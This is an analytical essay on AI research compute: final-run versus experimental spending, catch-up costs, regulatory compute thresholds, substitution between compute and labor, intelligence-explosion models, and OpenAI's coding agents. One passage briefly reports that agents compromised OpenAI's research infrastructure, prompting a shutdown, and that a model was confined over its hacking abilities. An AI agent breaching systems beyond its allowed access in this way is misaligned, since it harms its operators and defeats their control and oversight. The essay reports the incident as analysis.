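*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by contrast, argues that algorithmic improvements could continue to raise capabilities even if compute suddenly stopped advancing. Its first case is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. This position is closer to that of Whitfill and colleagues than it looks, because in their model a fixed stock of experimental compute still produces better algorithms, but ever more slowly. DeepSeek-V3 shows how much compute one set of improvements can save, but it doesn't show how fast such improvements would arrive without growing compute.

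Adding human researchers to the model changes little as long as their numbers grow slowly. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. Whether AI systems could supply much more research labor, and whether that labor could replace experiments, is a separate dispute.

The final-run share matters more to this model than Whitfill and colleagues suggest. Their proportional result holds only if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate or if experimental compute is about 0.95 times training compute. They call both conditions plausible. By Epoch AI's estimate, however, OpenAI's experiments cost nine times as much as its final runs, so the second condition fails and the result depends on the first, which requires a stable final-run share. GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that the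 share is stable.

The same equations give a rough estimate of the reallocation's net effect. Raising the share of compute spent on final runs from 10 to 50 percent makes those runs five times larger but cuts experiments to five ninths, which eventually leaves algorithms at about 57 percent of the efficiency they would otherwise have reached. The net gain is a factor of 2.9, or about 4.2 in the version with human researchers, where experiments matter less. In both versions of the model, OpenAI could have gained by shifting compute into final runs. It apparently didn't, which suggests that experiments are worth more than the model assumes, or that they serve other purposes, such as new products.

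### The cost of catching up

If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a company that already knows can skip much of that compute. Denain and Wu write that a follower might learn from the leaders by reading their publications, picking up rumors, training on text that their models generate, or studying a model's behavior to work out how they built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company focus its efforts.

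A follower that needed the same final runs as OpenAI in 2024 but only a fifth of the experiments would spend $1.4 billion instead of $5 billion. Waiting would reduce the cost further, since Epoch AI finds that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

If the argument is right, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs, 36 percent in this example. MiniMax's share, 22.6 percent, fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of large-scale distillation (training on another model's answers) and counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai's share, 12.3 percent, is close to OpenAI's. Slight evidence suggests that Z.ai also learned from a leader. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, though the model could have picked that up from AI-generated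 text on the web.

Denain and Wu conclude that three companies, each with a wide margin of error, can't settle the question. MiniMax's fit also depends on the uncertain cost of the Hailuo video models. And the share is an indirect test, because a follower that saves on one set of experiments may spend the money on another, as a company hoping to overtake the leaders would. Its share would then look like OpenAI's even though copying had saved it a great deal of money.

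DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a cheap model from a follower. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Nearly all of those hours went to pre-training. The figure is easy to misread because, as the report states, it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

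DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is therefore a final-run cost. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute is about 900 times as much, but the midpoint estimate for GPT-4o's final run, $44 million, is only about eight times as much. DeepSeek has not published what the excluded research cost, but the size of its cluster gives a rough idea. Renting the 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 per chip per hour would cost $36 million, and the official run occupied them for only 57 days. If the final run's share of DeepSeek's R&D compute was between those of OpenAI and MiniMax, the R&D compute behind the model cost $25 million to $58 million. That would still be cheap, but a rival could develop a similar model for $5.6 million only if it already knew what DeepSeek had learned from its experiments.

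### What legal thresholds count

Lawmakers also use training compute to help identify models that might be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). At the prices and utilization used above for GPT-4o, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $20 million.

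Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must count the compute that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters. *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (PPC Land) lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This count is somewhat broader than the final run, since Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI includes synthetic data generation under experiments. Trial runs fall outside the count because they don't update the parameters of the eventual model. The guidelines treat them as a separate, earlier step. In the definition quoted in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the large pre-training run "may take place after smaller experimental training runs".

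California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but it too leaves out the experiments that came before the original run.

Both laws count compute separately for each model, so a company's small experiments don't add up toward a threshold. Even at half the utilization of a final run, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs in 2024 would have bought about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the European threshold. Excluding this compute is reasonable if the aim is to identify powerful models, because many small experiments don't produce one. But the thresholds are then a poor measure of a company's capacity to develop such models. A company could cross them by moving compute from experiments to a final run, or use experiments to find methods that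 give a model the same abilities with less counted compute.

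## Whether scarce compute would limit automated AI research

The forecasts above assume that people do the research, but AI systems now do part of it. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. If AI systems took over the rest of the work, each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. Progress could then accelerate even if nobody built another chip, an outcome known as a software-only intelligence explosion.

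Skeptics reply that researchers need chips to run experiments, so a million automated researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for the same cluster. Epoch AI's finding seems to give them some support, since a company that spends nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs presumably needs its experiments. But a large share of cost shows only how much of an input a company uses at current prices. A law firm might once have spent heavily on both couriers and lawyers, though email could replace only the couriers. Similarly, the share spent on experiments doesn't show how well an AI company could manage if compute stayed fixed while researchers became abundant.

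### How replaceable an input is

Economists measure replaceability by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In the usual formula, output depends on two inputs, and σ stays the same however much of each a company uses:

output = (*a* × compute^ρ + (1 − *a*) × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight *a* sets how much compute matters relative to labor. When σ is 1, the formula becomes compute^*a* × labor^(1 − *a*). Inputs are called substitutes when their elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

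Suppose a company starts with one unit each of research labor and compute, weighted equally, and automation then multiplies its labor by ten while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times its original level.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Limit as labor grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
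| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a researcher who spends half of a 100-hour project working and half waiting for results. If the work goes ten times faster, the project takes 55 hours, so the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects in the same time. Even if the work took no time, the project would still take 50 hours because of the waiting.

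In every row of the table, compute starts out as half of the company's costs, provided the company divides its budget efficiently. The cost share therefore can't show which row is right, but it does help to set the weight on compute. The 2024 figures put compute at about 64 percent of OpenAI's R&D expense ($5 billion of $7.81 billion). With a weight of 0.64, ten times the labor multiplies output by 3.2, 2.3 and 1.5 at elasticities of 2, 1 and 0.5, respectively. Heavy spending on compute lowers the gain from extra labor in all three cases, but the elasticity determines whether that gain has a limit.

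### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of AI companies. In their model, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on research effort, which combines compute and labor by the formula above. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms also increase the supply of labor. With λ (the effect of extra effort) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) as before, the condition for an explosion with fixed compute depends on σ:

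- if σ is above 1, λ must exceed β;
- if σ is exactly 1, λ times labor's weight must exceed β;
- if σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would allow an explosion with a constant human staff and no automation. The earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI falls just short of the condition for substitutes.

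Their data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although these years add up to only 25. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental rate of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for their speed. Training compute comes from Epoch's database of models.

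The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace labor, a company should respond by using much more compute per employee. In the baseline model, each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58 percent rise in research compute per employee. This puts σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

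The alternative model counts experiments instead of operations. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that researchers need to test ideas on models near the size of the largest ones, so a useful experiment takes more compute as the frontier advances. The number of these experiments a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Operations became cheaper over the decade, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as expected if labor couldn't replace them. This model gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

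Estimates from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. They also warn that companies may have increased compute per employee for reasons other than its price, which would bias both estimates.

Another weakness is the measure of research compute, which relies on the same press figures that Epoch AI used for OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that every company in every year had OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio of research to training compute, one to three. They applied this ratio to the compute of published models, which is roughly final-run compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's experiments cost nine times as much as its final runs, rather than a third as much, so Whitfill and Wu understated the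 company's research compute by a factor of about 27.

An error of that size does not affect the estimate if it is constant, because the method compares changes over time within each company, and multiplying every year's research compute by 27 leaves the proportional changes the same. But if companies' compute for experiments grew faster than their compute for final runs between 2014 and 2024, compute per employee rose more than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and their baseline estimate is too low.

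The frontier estimate is less reliable. Research compute is always one third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and the data provide little evidence about how companies trade experiments against labor. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why this version fits the data so closely. The −0.10 is better read as an illustration of what follows if experiments must grow with the frontier than as a measurement.

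### Whether small experiments are enough

The main argument against a bottleneck is that good researchers need less compute. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's size reliably predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this saving in the frontier model as a constant factor, so it affects neither the estimate nor the conditions for an explosion. Automated researchers who kept improving at predicting large results from small tests would increase the saving over time, which would have the same effect as adding chips.

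Better researchers could also choose better experiments. If one experiment in ten yields something useful, a researcher who could predict which one would need only a tenth of the compute. Even perfect prediction would save no more than that, so labor might replace compute easily at first and hardly at all later. A formula with a constant elasticity of substitution can't represent that change.

Moving compute from final training runs to experiments would have a limited effect. If final runs take 10 percent of R&D compute, giving them up altogether would increase the compute for experiments by only 11 percent. At MiniMax, where they take 22.6 percent, the increase would be 29 percent. There is more to gain from the compute that already goes to experiments, some of which is wasted on failed jobs and idle chips. Automated researchers could run more experiments on the same cluster by catching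 failures early and keeping the chips busy.

However, some ideas prove useful only at scale. Whitfill and Wu mention that algorithms that suit a model the size of GPT-2 might be bad for one the size of GPT-4. A small test can also lead researchers to discard a method that would have worked in a larger model. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a faster engineering team can write code and set up tests in hours rather than days but still needs cluster time, power and clean data to validate its ideas. Faster work therefore makes the queue for hardware longer.

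Both sides are probably right about some kinds of research. Testing a faster way to run a calculation on a chip can take minutes, while testing a new pre-training recipe may require a large run. The average elasticity depends on how much research is of each kind, which neither Epoch's total for experiments nor the data from the four companies shows.

### What a model of automation leaves out

A newer model, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), assumes that AI can do only some research tasks. It distinguishes capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Tasks are complements, so the ones that still need people limit overall progress, which eventually stalls if only efficiency improves. Improving only capability spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks without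 adding to the supply of automated labor.

An explosion therefore requires capability and efficiency each to double more than once when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their ranges, 49 percent of draws produced an explosion. The result depends most on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

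"Compute" in this model means inference compute for running automated researchers. Tadepalli states that the model doesn't cover bottlenecks in experimental or training compute, so the 49 percent is not the chance that AI research overcomes a shortage of chips. He leaves the division of chips among inference, experiments and training to future research.

Combining Tadepalli's model with Whitfill and Wu's shows how much this omission could matter. Tadepalli assumes that β is positive. If experimental compute is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between it and labor is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, so none of his draws would produce one. If the elasticity is 1, the return on efficiency is multiplied by labor's weight. With a weight of 0.55, the central estimate falls from 1.07 to about 0.59, if the rest of the calibration stays the same. The result would stay near 49 percent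 only if labor and experiments are substitutes.

The weight of 0.55 comes from a formula that Tadepalli himself used a month later, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Doubling labor alone raises progress by 46 percent, and doubling both inputs doubles it. METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Counting the extra compute reduces AI's share to less than 50 percent. AI's share is partly a matter of definition, since by this argument Anthropic would have bought the compute because AI had sped up its staff.

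The same evaluation gives a rough check on the elasticity. O'Shei reports that progress on an internal capabilities index doubled in a year, while staff said informally that AI tools had made them twelve times as productive. With fixed compute, twelve times the labor would raise progress 3.9 times under Tadepalli's formula, or 2.0 times at an elasticity of 0.5 with the same weights. Anthropic's compute also grew, which should have raised progress further. Either something other than labor held progress back, or the staff overestimated their gains, which is quite possible in informal reports.

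### Coding agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 a day of coding-agent inference, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one researcher in ten used more than $7,000. The median had been near zero in February, according to Willison (2026). Before June, agents in the research organization ran for less total time than its people worked, but by mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted a trend to the spending data and found that spending had recently doubled about once a month.

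The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI doesn't say that experiments grew as fast as agent use, and they could hardly have done so for long. The company's computing power had been quadrupling each year, or growing about 12 percent a month, so experiments that doubled every month would have had to shrink rapidly. Agents alone can't explain the rise, because OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

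OpenAI expects researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It also warns that compute is "another gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles diminish. OpenAI has reasons to want more compute, but this warning is consistent with the rest of its account.

Events at OpenAI in July and August came close to testing what happens when compute is cut. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted to new restrictions. On August 7, OpenAI confined its new model Astra to more secure environments because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 percent. Allocation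 to other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute before the cut, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers had other uses ready for the freed chips, and August still set the record for experiments per experimenter. The episode shows that researchers can replace experiments on one model with experiments on another, but not that labor can replace compute, because total compute hardly changed. If anything, compute seems to have been scarce, since other work absorbed the chips so quickly. We can't tell from GPU allocations whether the substitute experiments taught researchers as much about frontier models as the original ones would have, which is the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

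Agents have also become better at working alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's follow-up report in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports agent bills of up to $23,000 a day among top researchers and quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

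The elasticity depends on the type of work. Judgment about which experiments to run is the labor most likely to replace compute. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's agents, while research code, technical help and the monitoring of runs had all expanded. Monitoring can save compute by catching failed runs early, but agents that write code and fix infrastructure mostly let researchers run more experiments, which increases the demand for chips. For now, OpenAI's agents probably complement compute more than they replace it, though this could change if they became good at choosing experiments.

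### Inference as research labor

At $600 a day and 250 working days a year, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would use $150,000 of inference at customer prices, though they cost OpenAI less than that. This inference is economically labor, but because automated researchers run on chips, a company may well record it as R&D compute.

If companies counted inference for research agents as R&D compute, their accounts would become harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on R&D compute, including $500 million on final runs, and then adds $2 billion of inference for agents. The share spent on final runs falls from 10 to 7 percent, and spending on "experiments" rises from $4.5 billion to $6.5 billion, even if the company tests no more ideas than before. Neither figure would have changed if it had spent the $2 billion on salaries instead. This hardly affects the 2024 estimate for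 OpenAI, which predates the heavy use of agents, but it could distort comparisons with 2026 and later.

Estimates of the elasticity would also become less reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, though they considered 2024 a borderline case. Anyone who repeated their method on 2026 data without separating out the agents would see compute per employee rise sharply, and might conclude that experiments had replaced researchers when AI labor had replaced human labor.

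Agents and experiments also compete for the same chips. If AI did all research labor and Tadepalli's formula held, a company would make the most progress by giving 55 percent of its R&D chips to agents and 45 percent to experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If labor and experiments are substitutes, companies should respond by moving chips from experiments to agents. If they are complements, companies should move chips from agents to experiments, because each chip would supply more labor than the experiments could use.
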